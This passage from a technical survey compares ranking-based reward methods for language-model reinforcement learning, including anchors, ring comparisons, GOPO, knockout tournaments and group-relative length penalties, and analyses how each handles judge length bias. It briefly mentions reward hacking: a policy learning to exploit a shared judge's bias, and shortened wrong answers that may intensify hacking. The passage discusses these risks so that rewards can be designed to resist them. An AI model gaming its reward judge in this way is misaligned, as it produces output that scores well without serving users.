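Anchors and voting together raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent. Anchors alone account for 3.6 of the 5.5 points. For a policy that answers without reasoning, anchors raised the score from 32.3 to 35.2 per cent, but adding voting lowered it slightly, to 34.8.

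Ranking-based rewards use more judge calls than a single comparison with a reference, so the extra computation could explain the gain. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the token-probability method the same number of calls. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, it reached 32.8 per cent with majority voting and 30.1 per cent with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 per cent for win counts and 35.8 per cent for anchors. How the reward combines the judge's verdicts therefore seems to matter more than the number of calls.

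Adding anchors improved performance, but 8 or 16 were enough for most of the gain, and performance levelled off or fell slightly at 256. Wang and colleagues suspect that a very large set contains many near-duplicates.

### Comparing neighbours in a ring

Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judge calls. NVIDIA reduced this to 16 in its preference training for *Nemotron 3 Nano* by arranging the responses in a ring. The judge compares each response with the next, and the last with the first. Each response appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a consistent preference for one position affects all responses about equally.

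Wins alone would be a poor reward here, because so much would depend on a response's neighbours. With a consistent judge and a random arrangement, the eighth-best response would beat both its neighbours 27 per cent of the time and earn as much as the best one. NVIDIA avoids this by using the judge's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. The base reward is the average of the two scores that response $i$ receives:

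$$R_i^{\text{base}} = \frac{s_i^{(i-1,\,i)} + s_i^{(i,\,i+1)}}{2}$$

The superscripts show which two responses the judge was comparing. A response that scores 4 beside one neighbour and 3 beside the other gets 3.5.

The judge's separate ranking score $s_r$, from 1 to 6, comes in only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. The scores then become

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

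If both responses score 4 and the judge slightly prefers the first ($s_r = 3$), the scores become 4.5 and 3.5, the same gap as an ordinary one-point difference. But if the judge considers the first response far superior ($s_r = 1$), they become 6.5 and 1.5. The gap is then five points, and the first score is above the top of the five-point scale. If the original scores had been 4 and 3, the same ranking score would not have changed them, so a tie can produce a gap five times as large as a one-point difference does.

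How often this happens depends on how consistent the judge's scores are. A consistent judge that gives two responses the same helpfulness score should choose a ranking score of 3 or 4. But the reward used to train the judge compares each score separately with its reference label and does not penalise contradictions between scores. Averaging over the two comparisons halves the effect of a single extreme tie-break on the final reward, to 1.25 points, which is still large compared with typical differences between good answers. Limiting the adjustment to half a point would break ties without creating gaps larger than an ordinary one-point difference.

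The ring connects all 16 responses, but the reward does not use these connections to correct for the strength of a response's neighbours. If the judge scores an average response more generously beside a bad one, that response gets a higher reward because of its place in the ring. The method is therefore a hybrid that collects scores through comparisons but does not compute an overall ranking.

### Replacing scores with ranks

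A ranking does not require a judge that compares responses. Choi and colleagues use a conventional reward model, sort the group by its scores, and then discard the scores. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$ in a group of $G$, with 1 the best, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

GOPO always gives the best response +2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. It otherwise leaves GRPO unchanged.

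The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, sampling eight responses per prompt. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 judged which policy's response was better. Against a GRPO policy at the same stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter GOPO policy won 52 to 61 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59 per cent on chat. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the final win rates were between 49 and 55 per cent. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and its policies at that point were roughly as good as the final GRPO ones.

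Some of this speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages always have an average square of 1, because of the division by the standard deviation. For GOPO the average square is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

or 1.71 for a group of eight and 1.51 for a group of 16. Choi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the gradient grows by the same factor. They see the larger gradients as part of the reason why GOPO learns faster, and they also find that it moves away from the starting model more quickly.

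That makes it hard to attribute GOPO's faster learning to the ranks themselves. For eight responses, GOPO's advantages are 1.31 times those that GRPO would compute from evenly spaced win counts. To separate the effect of ranking from that of step size, one could repeat the comparison after dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 or multiplying those of ordinary GRPO by 1.31. If GRPO then learned as fast as GOPO, the original difference in speed would be due to step size.

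### A model that ranks several responses at once

Niu and colleagues trained a judge that reads four responses together and outputs their order. In open-ended tasks, they turn a response's rank $\rho_i$ into an evenly spaced reward between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \frac{\rho_{\max} - \rho_i}{\rho_{\max} - 1}$$

For tasks with a verifier, the rank adds a small bonus to the score for correctness, $v_i$, which is 0 or 1:

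$$r_i = v_i + 0.1\tanh\left(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho_i} - 1\right)$$

The bonus is always below 0.1, so a wrong answer cannot outscore a correct one. But the tanh function flattens out quickly, so the formula hardly distinguishes the best responses from one another. With eight ranks, the top three receive bonuses of 0.100, 0.100 and 0.093 (rounded to three decimals), while the bottom three receive 0.032, 0.014 and 0.

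If all the responses are correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and GRPO scales that difference up to full strength. Training could then suppress correct answers just for ranking below other correct answers. To prevent this, Niu and colleagues keep the advantage of a correct response at or above −0.001 and that of a wrong one at or below +0.001.

A group of eight responses takes two calls to the judge, each ranking four. Ranks from separate calls are not directly comparable, because the best of four weak responses gets the same rank as the best of four strong ones. For verifiable tasks, Niu and colleagues combine the lists by sorting responses by correctness, then by length in bands of 2,048 tokens, then by the judge's rank. A correct response in a shorter band therefore always ranks above a correct response in a longer one, whichever the judge preferred. Removing the length rule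 raised the average length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens and barely changed its average accuracy on mathematics, which went from 47.1 to 47.2 per cent.

In their main test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the version with the verifier averaged 65.9 per cent on mathematics and 64.8 per cent on logic puzzles, compared with 62.9 and 54.3 per cent for GRPO. The writing experiments show the effect of ranks more clearly, because some changed only the reward formula. When Niu and colleagues replaced the scores of two existing reward models with ranks, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's WritingBench score rose from 72.9 to 73.6 with one and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Switching to their own ranking judge raised it to 81.3, so most of the improvement came from the new judge. Reading the responses side by side may have helped the judge, but its training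 data also differed from those of the other two models.

### Knockout tournaments

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses through repeated tournaments. In the simplest version, the judge compares eight responses in random pairs, and the winners are paired again at random until one is left. Each win earns a point. A tournament takes only seven comparisons, but a response's score depends heavily on the random pairings. The second-best response, for example, has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and earning no points. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the tournament up to eight times with new pairings, add up the points, and rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.

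Repeating the tournament averages out the luck but does not space the rewards evenly. In a group of eight with a consistent judge, the best response earns 3 points per tournament and the second-best averages only 1.43. The table shows the advantages by rank for such a group, assuming that all responses have the correct format and the tournament runs many times.

| Rank | Win counts with GRPO | GOPO | Repeated knockout with GRPO |
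|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.53 | +2.00 | +2.32 |
| 2 | +1.09 | +1.43 | +0.61 |
| 3 | +0.65 | +0.86 | +0.14 |
| 4 | +0.22 | +0.29 | −0.21 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.29 | −0.46 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.86 | −0.64 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −1.43 | −0.80 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −2.00 | −0.96 |

The knockout reinforces only the top three responses, and most of that reinforcement goes to the winner, even if the runner-up is almost as good. In another version, the judge reads four responses at once and two advance, which weakens the preference for a single winner.

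Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports using web searches. After two passes through the data, their best tournament setting scored 55.1 on Deep Research Bench, compared with 50.6 for win rates over all pairs and 50.7 for the best method that scored each report separately. But results varied widely between settings. With pairs and three repeats, the score fell from 52.3 after the first pass to 47.8 after the second, while with four repeats it rose from 46.3 to 55.0. The ten tournament settings averaged 51.8 after the second pass, only about a point above the best alternatives. Since each result comes from a single training run, some of the best setting's lead may be due to chance.

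The format reward adds 1 for a correctly formatted response, and the tournament reward is also at most 1. A tournament winner without the required format therefore scores about the same as a last-placed response with it.

### Comparisons when the verifier gives no signal

Tournaments can also supplement a verifier, which gives no signal when all responses in a group are correct or all are wrong. Such groups are common. Niu and colleagues found that the share of groups with mixed results fell below 40 per cent late in training. Some algorithms discard groups without mixed results and sample new ones, which wastes the computation already used on them.

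*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) passes only these groups to a judge, which compares the reasoning traces. As each response finishes, the judge compares it with the current best, median and worst. The method then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, as Chatbot Arena does with its users' votes. Simple win counts would be misleading because a response that arrives early may face very different opponents from one that arrives late. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win over a strong opponent raises a response's estimated strength more than a win over a weak one. The fit also penalizes large strengths. Without this penalty, the estimates could grow without limit whenever the verdicts agreed perfectly with one order, because no finite gap in strength makes a win certain. The method rescales the strengths to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as rewards.

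With an 8-billion-parameter policy, this method improved results on competition mathematics and programming by an average of 7.6 per cent over training with the verifier alone. Training was 27 to 41 per cent faster, and it saved nearly half the computation for generating responses, mainly because fewer responses were wasted. The risk is that when every answer in a group is wrong, the response with the most convincing trace gets a positive advantage, and training reinforces its wrong answer along with its reasoning. The limits that Niu and colleagues place on advantages almost entirely prevent this, but they also remove most of the positive signal from such groups.

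### What the comparisons cost

The methods differ greatly in how many judge calls they need. The table gives the number for one group of 16 responses, without repeated votes unless stated.

| Method | Judge calls | Responses per call |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of four | 4 | 4 |
| One knockout tournament | 15 | 2 |
| Scoring each response separately | 16 | 1 |
| Ring of neighbours | 16 | 2 |
| Three live opponents (uniform groups only) | 42 | 2 |
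| Three knockout tournaments | 45 | 2 |
| Win counts over all pairs | 120 | 2 |
| Eight anchors | 128 | 2 |
| Win counts, eight votes per pair | 960 | 2 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes per pair | 1,024 | 2 |

GOPO also needs 16 calls, but to a conventional reward model, which uses much less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save calls, but in their main experiments, with eight responses and eight anchors, the anchor method took 64 comparisons per prompt and win counts took 28. Anchors take $mn$ comparisons and win counts take $m(m-1)/2$, so anchors save calls only if there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ of them. Wang and colleagues calculate the number for win counts correctly, but describe it as growing in proportion to $m \log m$, when it grows with the square of $m$. A sorting algorithm could manage $m \log m$ (merge sort orders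 16 responses in at most 49 comparisons), but their method compares every pair.

Training with anchors was still faster, taking 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for win counts, possibly because the judge can compare a response with its anchors as soon as the response is finished, while win counts have to wait for the rest of the group. Eight votes per pair required eight times as many calls but added only 1.2 hours to training with anchors and 2.0 hours with win counts. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel with the training, so judging probably wasn't the main bottleneck.

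Judging took far longer for Yang and colleagues, whose judge had 72 billion parameters and read long research reports. Training took 88.6 hours with all pairs and 67.8 hours with three tournaments, but averaged 11.5 hours for methods that scored each report separately. Training with a single tournament took 59.7 hours, although it needed seven judge calls per prompt, one fewer than separate scoring. The number of calls is therefore only a rough guide to training time. Each comparison requires the judge to read at least two reports, and each round of a tournament must wait for the previous one to end.

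Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *IRPM* that a generative judge can learn from comparisons without making them during policy training. Their judge writes a critique of a single response, then scores that response. While the judge is being trained, it scores the preferred and rejected responses in a pair several times each, and earns a reward when the preferred response scores higher. Once trained, it can score 16 responses in 16 calls.

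They used this judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent. A policy trained with a pairwise judge of the same size did less well, although that judge made 32 comparisons for each group of eight responses and the separate scores took only eight calls. (The saving looks larger than it had to be, since comparing all pairs once would have taken 28.)

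Yang and colleagues found the opposite. Separate scoring averaged 39.0 after the first pass, while comparing all pairs reached 46.3. Their judge was a prompted general chat model, while the judge in *IRPM* was trained specifically to give comparable scores. This may explain the disagreement, although the tasks also differed. The choice between scores and comparisons may therefore depend on the judge's training, and a developer who can train a good scoring judge may have little reason to use comparisons.

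## What ranking does and does not do about length bias

One argument for ranking-based rewards is that they should protect training from a judge's biases, including length bias. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for agents that plan trips and write research reports. As such an agent improves, its responses become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time gives them all similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. In one example, repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses. The paper attributes this to randomness in the judge's output and a preference for length, and notes that GRPO amplifies both when it divides by the scores' small standard deviation. *ArenaRL* instead ranks the responses in a tournament.

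The argument holds for random error but not for length bias. Extra comparisons average out errors that vary from one verdict to the next, but a length preference pushes every verdict in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues do cancel one systematic bias, the preference for the first or second position, by comparing each pair in both orders. This does not reduce length bias, because swapping the order doesn't change which response is longer.

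### One inflated score

Ranking limits the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose a judge gives four responses 9.0, 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, and the first score is far too high. The table shows the advantages computed from the scores, from their ranks with GRPO's usual standardisation, and from GOPO's fixed scale.

| Score | Standardised scores | Standardised ranks | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +1.73 | +1.34 | +2.00 |
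| 3.2 | −0.54 | +0.45 | +0.67 |
| 3.1 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| 3.0 | −0.62 | −1.34 | −2.00 |

With scores, training reinforces only the first response and suppresses the other three almost equally. Ranks restore the distinctions among those three. Ranking helps more in larger groups, because the standardised advantage in a group of $G$ responses can reach $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses and 3.87 for 16. GOPO's maximum for 16 responses is still 2.

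But the inflated response still ranks first. If the judge gave it 9.0 because it was long, all three rules reinforce it, and GOPO reinforces it most strongly in this group.

### A judge that orders by length

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a response's quality $q$ and a bonus $b$ that grows with length. A longer response then outranks a better, shorter one whenever

$$b_{\text{long}} - b_{\text{short}} > q_{\text{short}} - q_{\text{long}}$$

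If the differences in bonus are smaller than every gap in quality, ranking removes the bias completely. Qualities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 with bonuses of 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give scores of 4, 3.5, 2 and 1.5, and the order is unchanged. Standardising the scores instead of ranking them would raise the second response's advantage from 0.45 to 0.73.

When responses are equally good, however, even a tiny length bonus determines the whole order. The next table shows four equally good responses, each about 10 per cent longer than the one before, scored by a judge that adds 0.01 points for each increase in length.

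| Length in tokens | Score | Centred score | Standardised score | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.50 | −0.015 | −1.34 | −2.00 |
| 440 | 3.51 | −0.005 | −0.45 | −0.67 |
| 484 | 3.52 | +0.005 | +0.45 | +0.67 |
| 532 | 3.53 | +0.015 | +1.34 | +2.00 |

Subtracting only the mean, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves the length preference tiny. Standardisation multiplies it by 89, and ranking enlarges it at least as much. *ArenaFlow* (2026), another method for training agents, turns tournament ranks into evenly spaced rewards and then standardises them, so the size of the advantages it computes does not depend on how much the responses in a group differ.

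Ranking can even be worse than standardisation. If the 400-token response is replaced with a poor one that scores 1.0, the standardised advantages of the three good responses are +0.57, +0.58 and +0.59, so the length preference has almost no effect. GOPO gives the same three responses −0.67, +0.67 and +2.00, so training suppresses a good response for being slightly shorter than the other two. Choi and colleagues consider it a strength that GOPO amplifies "even small but reliable ordinal differences", but a length preference can also be small in any one group and reliable across thousands of groups.

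A judge could avoid the problem by declaring a tie between equally good responses, but judges seldom do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, and the judges chose a tie far less often than the annotators did. In 57 per cent of the cases where the five best judges agreed on a verdict that the annotators rejected, the judges had picked a winner and the annotators had chosen a tie. The judges also chose the longer response more often than the annotators did, but only when the lengths were far apart. For overall quality, they chose it 0.2 percentage points less often than the annotators when the lengths were within 25 per cent of each other, and 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not explain all of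 this.

In other settings, judges only weakly prefer longer answers. When AI judges ranked the answers of five models in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer ranked higher in 53.7 per cent of the implied pairs. If a judge with this preference compared eight equally good responses, and its verdicts were otherwise random, the longest response would win an average of 3.76 of its seven comparisons instead of 3.5, and its average advantage would be about +0.2. If the judge always preferred the longer response, that advantage would be +1.53.

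Inconsistent verdicts therefore weaken the effect of a length preference, and methods that make verdicts more consistent strengthen it again. If the longer of two equally good responses wins 60 per cent of single verdicts, it wins 73 per cent of majority votes of nine verdicts. The voting and cycle repair used by Wang and colleagues make real differences in quality clearer, but they also amplify any bias that most verdicts share.

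### Response lengths in the ranking experiments

Two of the main papers on ranking-based rewards do not show whether responses grew longer. Choi and colleagues give no average lengths, and the sample outputs in their appendix run from 96 to 99 words for both GOPO and GRPO, which is too uniform to reveal a trend. Their evaluator, GPT-5, considered verbosity as one of five criteria decided by majority, so an overlong response could still win. Wang and colleagues report length-controlled win rates, which suggest that longer answers alone do not explain their gains, but they do not report the lengths of the answers or reasoning traces.

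*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using the policy as its own judge. Qwen3-8B writes four responses to a prompt, then compares every pair four times, twice in each order. A response's reward depends on the share of verdicts it wins and on a length rule. In an experiment on summarising news articles without the length rule, the average response passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations, close to the limit of 1,024. With the rule, it stayed at around 600.

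This growth happened despite the pairwise comparisons and a judge prompt that listed conciseness as a criterion and included an instruction to ignore length.

The setup may have sped up the growth, because the judge was also being trained. It received a reward of +1 for each verdict that agreed with the overall ranking of the group and −1 for each that contradicted it. If most verdicts favour longer responses, this reward trains the judge to favour them more consistently. A judge with fixed parameters would not change in this way.

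Ou and colleagues also trained the model with an online version of DPO, in which it compared pairs of its own responses using the same judge prompt and no length rule. Its summaries became 69 per cent longer than before training, compared with 12 per cent for SERL. GPT-4o still slightly preferred SERL's summaries, with a win rate of 55 per cent.

### Restricting comparisons by length

Ranking does not remove a length preference, so some methods control length in the comparison itself. For example, *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) compares every response with the one of median length and ranks them by how far they score above or below it. This avoids comparisons between responses with the largest differences in length. But if the judge simply adds points for length, the choice of reference response does not change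 the ranking, because every response keeps its own length bonus.

SERL instead discards comparisons between responses of very different lengths and gives more weight to wins by shorter ones. With $M$ pairs and $K$ verdicts per pair, a response's reward is

$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{\text{wins of } y_i} \frac{\operatorname{len}(\text{loser})}{\operatorname{len}(\text{winner})}, \qquad \text{counting only wins with } 0.8 < \frac{\operatorname{len}(\text{winner})}{\operatorname{len}(\text{loser})} < 1.2$$

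A shorter winner earns up to 1.25 for a verdict, and a longer one as little as 0.83. The width of the band fits the finding of Mikhailov and colleagues that judges favour length no more than people do when the lengths are close. (The band is slightly lopsided. If one response is 22 per cent longer than the other, a win for the shorter one counts and a win for the longer one does not.)

In the example above, with four equally good responses and a judge that always prefers the longer one, each of the three longest now gets credit only for beating the next shorter one. Each of these three has an advantage of about +0.58, so the longest no longer gets more than the middle two. The shortest still gets −1.73 because it never wins.

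A more serious problem is that the formula divides by all the comparisons, including the discarded ones. Suppose three summaries have 300, 310 and 320 words, and the shorter ones are better. A fourth has 500 words and is the best of the four. All its comparisons are discarded, so its reward is 0 and its advantage is −0.90, the same as the worst summary's. An excellent 150-word summary in its place would get the same reward. The rule penalises any response whose length is unusual for its group, which could by itself explain why the average length stayed so stable. Giving such a response the group's average reward would neither reinforce nor suppress it.

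The same formula affects the judge's training. In this example, the judge earns −1 for correctly preferring the 500-word summary to the 300-word one, because that verdict contradicts the ranking.

With the full SERL method, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent, while its answers became 3 per cent shorter. Its stories became 21 per cent longer, although the prompt always asked for about 200 words. For the experiment without the length rule, Ou and colleagues report only the change in length, so the rule's effect on quality is unknown. They also did not test the band and the weighting separately.

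### Rewarding the shorter of two good responses

*Think When You Need* (Yang, Lin and Yu, 2025) includes length in the reward for every pair of responses, then sums each response's rewards over all its pairs. The constant $\alpha$ sets the reward for quality, and $\beta$ sets the reward for brevity.

| Task | Pair | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a verifier | Correct and wrong | $+\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ |
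| With a verifier | Both correct, first shorter | $+\beta$ | $-\beta$ |
| With a verifier | Both correct, same length | 0 | 0 |
| With a verifier | Both wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Open-ended | First better and shorter | $+(\alpha+\beta)$ | $-(\alpha+\beta)$ |
| Open-ended | First better but longer | $+\alpha$ | $-\alpha$ |

For mathematics, Yang and colleagues used groups of eight responses with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 1$. They added two artificial responses to the comparisons, one wrong and one correct with the maximum length, but left both out when computing advantages. Under GRPO's usual formula, the influence of length depends on how many of the eight real responses are correct.

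| Correct responses | Shortest correct | Longest correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.12 | +0.88 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.72 | +0.02 | −2.58 |
| 8 | +1.53 | −1.53 | – |

Differences in reward come almost entirely from correctness on a hard question, but only from length on an easy one that every response solves. In the easy case, training suppresses the longer half of the correct responses. The artificial responses do not prevent this because they add the same amount to every correct response's reward.

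Yang and colleagues derive a minimum $\alpha$ that ensures no correct response earns less than a wrong one, which is 3 for this group size. Their derivation compares rewards from different groups, which GRPO never does. Within a group, every correct response earns more than every wrong one if $\alpha > \beta(N-2)/N$, or 0.75 here. Neither condition guarantees that a correct response has a positive advantage.

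The results fit this pattern. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 2,879 tokens across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 4,137 after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 49.8 per cent, compared with 49.4. Responses were 42 per cent shorter on MATH-500, with accuracy 2.5 points higher, and 23 per cent shorter on the much harder AIME 2024, with the same accuracy. Accuracy was lower only on AMC, another mathematics competition, at 63.0 per cent compared with 65.0. Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

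The experiments on open-ended instructions used groups of four responses, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. With $\beta = 3$, the reasoning traces of both a 1.5- and a 7-billion-parameter model shrank almost to nothing, while ordinary training kept them at about 1,000 and 1,500 characters, respectively. The smaller model's responses were still about as good as those from ordinary training, and the larger model's wins against ordinary training exceeded its losses by about 10 per cent of all comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, the traces shrank more slowly and the advantage over ordinary training was larger. These everyday instructions apparently needed little reasoning. However, DeepSeek-R1 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the evaluation would not reveal a bias in the judge that the policy had learned to exploit.

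Yang and colleagues also propose a version for conventional reward models. A response loses reward for every shorter response with an equal or higher score, but never enough to fall below the next lower score. This rule changes nothing for the four responses scored 3.50 to 3.53, because every shorter response has a lower score. It preserves the judge's order, including any part that comes from length. The pairwise version fails in the same way when the judge always prefers the longer response, because the bonus for winning while shorter never applies.

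### Equal quality and noisy verdicts

SERL and *Think When You Need* both assume that the shorter of two equally good responses should get a higher reward. This assumption is reasonable if the judge has accounted for everything useful in the longer one. If the judge overlooks a helpful example or an important exception, the rule rewards responses that leave it out.

For open-ended tasks, Yang and colleagues show that a better response always earns more in total than a worse one if $\beta < 2\alpha/(N-2)$. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, a judge is close to guessing when two responses are nearly equal, and the length rule then tips the balance. If the longer response wins a comparison with probability $p$, it earns more than the shorter one on average, counting only their direct comparisons, when

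$$p > \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2\alpha+\beta}$$

In SERL, a response that is $\rho$ times as long as its opponent, within the band, must win with a probability above $\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$.

| Rule | Share of verdicts the longer response must win |
|---|---|
| Plain win counts | 50.0% |
| SERL, 10 per cent longer | 54.8% |
| SERL, just under 20 per cent longer | 59.0% |
| *Think When You Need*, $\alpha=5$, $\beta=1$ | 54.5% |
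| *Think When You Need*, $\alpha=5$, $\beta=3$ | 61.5% |

Each rule therefore corrects for a particular amount of length bias. Suppose the longer response wins 58 per cent of verdicts. If the two responses are equally good, this is length bias, and a threshold of 61.5 per cent rightly prevents the longer one from being rewarded for its length. If the longer one is slightly better but the judge often fails to detect this, the same threshold makes training favour the worse response. Majority voting among nine verdicts would raise the longer response's share from 58 to 69 per cent and put it ahead in both cases.

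The verdicts alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a separate test with padded responses can. If the judge prefers the padded version of a response to the original with probability $p$, the value of $\beta$ that offsets this preference is

$$\beta = \alpha\,\frac{2p-1}{1-p}$$

For $\alpha = 5$, a judge that picks the padded version 55 per cent of the time requires a $\beta$ of about 1.1, and one that picks it 60 per cent of the time requires 2.5. The second value is above 1.67, the limit for keeping better responses ahead of worse ones in a group of eight, so a judge this biased would need correcting before its verdicts are used in the reward.

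## Adding a length term relative to the group

Developers can also leave the judge's comparisons unchanged and adjust the resulting rewards for length. Because a hard proof needs more tokens than a reply to a greeting, many methods compare a response's length with the lengths of the others in its group rather than with a fixed number of tokens.

### The penalty in Kimi k1.5

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, describe an early version, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train a reasoning model on questions with checkable answers. For a response of $T_i$ tokens, in a group whose shortest and longest responses have $T_{\min}$ and $T_{\max}$ tokens, they compute

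$$\ell_i = 0.5 - \frac{T_i - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

The result runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response gets $\ell_i$ as its length reward, and a wrong one gets $\min(0, \ell_i)$, so length can lower a wrong response's reward but never raise it. The training reward is the correctness reward plus a weighted length reward. With lengths of 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens, the length rewards are −0.50, +0.07, +0.36 and +0.50 if all four responses are correct, and −0.50, 0, 0 and 0 if all are wrong.

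*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this also encourages wrong responses to be shorter, which may intensify reward hacking. This risk is small when a group contains both correct and wrong responses. If a correct answer earns 1 and the weight is 1, the longest correct response still gets at least 0.5, and no wrong response gets more than 0. When every response is wrong, however, their rewards differ only because of length. Under GRPO, the longest of the four would get an advantage of −1.73 and the other three would get +0.58 each. Training would then reinforce three wrong answers on a question where the policy may need to reason for longer.

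*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested a different length reward, applying it either to correct answers only or to all answers. Applying it only to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses. According to the paper, when wrong answers also get the length reward, a short wrong answer and a long correct one earn similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers. Kimi's rule is less exposed to this problem because its wrong answers cannot earn a bonus.

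Du and colleagues also found that the penalty could slow early training, so they began without it and later added it at a constant strength. After the main training, they used it again in a separate phase, with a shorter maximum response length, to produce a model that reasons more briefly.

### Group Relative Length Control

NVIDIA adapted this idea to a judge's scores. The base reward in *Nemotron 3 Nano* comes from the ring of pairwise comparisons, and Group Relative Length Control then changes it in two steps. The first step gives each reasoning trace a weight between 0 for the longest in the group and 1 for the shortest:

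$$w_i = 1 - \frac{T_i - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

This is Kimi's $\ell_i$ plus 0.5. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight to get a centred weight $\tilde w_i$, repeats the calculation for the length of the answer, and adds both to the base reward:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{trace}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

The second step adds a quality-gated bonus. The response with the shortest trace gets an extra 0.5 points if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The response with the shortest answer gets 0.5 points on the same condition, so one response can earn both bonuses. In a group of 16, the four responses with the highest base rewards meet the condition, or more if scores tie at the threshold.

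Separate terms for trace and answer matter because traces are usually much longer, so differences in answer length would hardly affect a single term for total length. With separate terms, the longest answer is penalized as much relative to the shortest answer as the longest trace is relative to the shortest trace, even if the answers differ by a few hundred tokens and the traces by several thousand. The trace term also penalizes the length of reasoning that the judge never reads.

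Centring the length term keeps the group's average reward equal to the judge's average score (apart from the bonuses), which makes the reward curve easier to interpret during training. It doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean anyway.

Unlike Kimi's rule, the first step applies regardless of a response's quality. A judge's scores do not divide responses into right and wrong, so there is no obvious score below which a response should stop benefiting from brevity. NVIDIA sets such a threshold only for the bonuses.

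### A group of four responses

The table shows how NVIDIA's formula changes the rewards and GRPO advantages of four hypothetical responses to the same prompt. Their quality rises with length, but the gains get smaller. The traces have 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens, and each answer is a tenth as long as its trace.

| Response | Quality | Trace | Length adjustment | Final reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, with length |
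|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 8,000 | −0.61 | 3.39 | +0.93 | −0.32 |
| B | 3.8 | 4,000 | −0.04 | 3.76 | +0.56 | +0.78 |
| C | 3.6 | 2,000 | +0.25 | 3.85 | +0.19 | +1.03 |
| D | 2.6 | 1,000 | +0.39 | 2.99 | −1.67 | −1.49 |

The mean reward is 3.5 before and after the adjustment. Response A starts half a point above the mean and ends 0.11 below it, so training suppresses the best response in the group. Response C, barely above average before the adjustment, gets the strongest reinforcement. D has the shortest trace and answer but gets neither bonus, because its quality is only 2.6 and the threshold is 3.88 (with the usual interpolation between scores). Only A, the longest response, exceeds the threshold.

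A is 0.2 points better than B but uses twice as many tokens, and a developer who pays for those tokens may prefer B. In that case, reinforcing B more strongly than A is reasonable. Suppressing A is harder to defend, because GRPO applies the negative advantage to every token of the response, which also makes the policy less likely to produce whatever made A the best answer.

If both coefficients were below 0.41 instead of 0.5, A would stay above the mean, and below 0.175 it would also stay first. These limits hold only for this group. When the best response leads by less, a smaller length term is enough to push it below the mean, so no fixed coefficient is safe for every prompt.

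The method works as intended when the shortest response is also the best. If A and D exchange their quality scores, D's reward becomes 4.0 + 0.39 + 1.0 = 5.39, and A's falls to 1.99. As a side effect, the bonuses raise the group's mean by 0.25 because they are not centred, and the advantage of B, which is nearly as good as D, drops from +0.56 to +0.01. In NVIDIA's groups of 16, the two bonuses raise the mean by only about 0.06, so the other responses lose less.

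### Does the design protect hard prompts and good answers?

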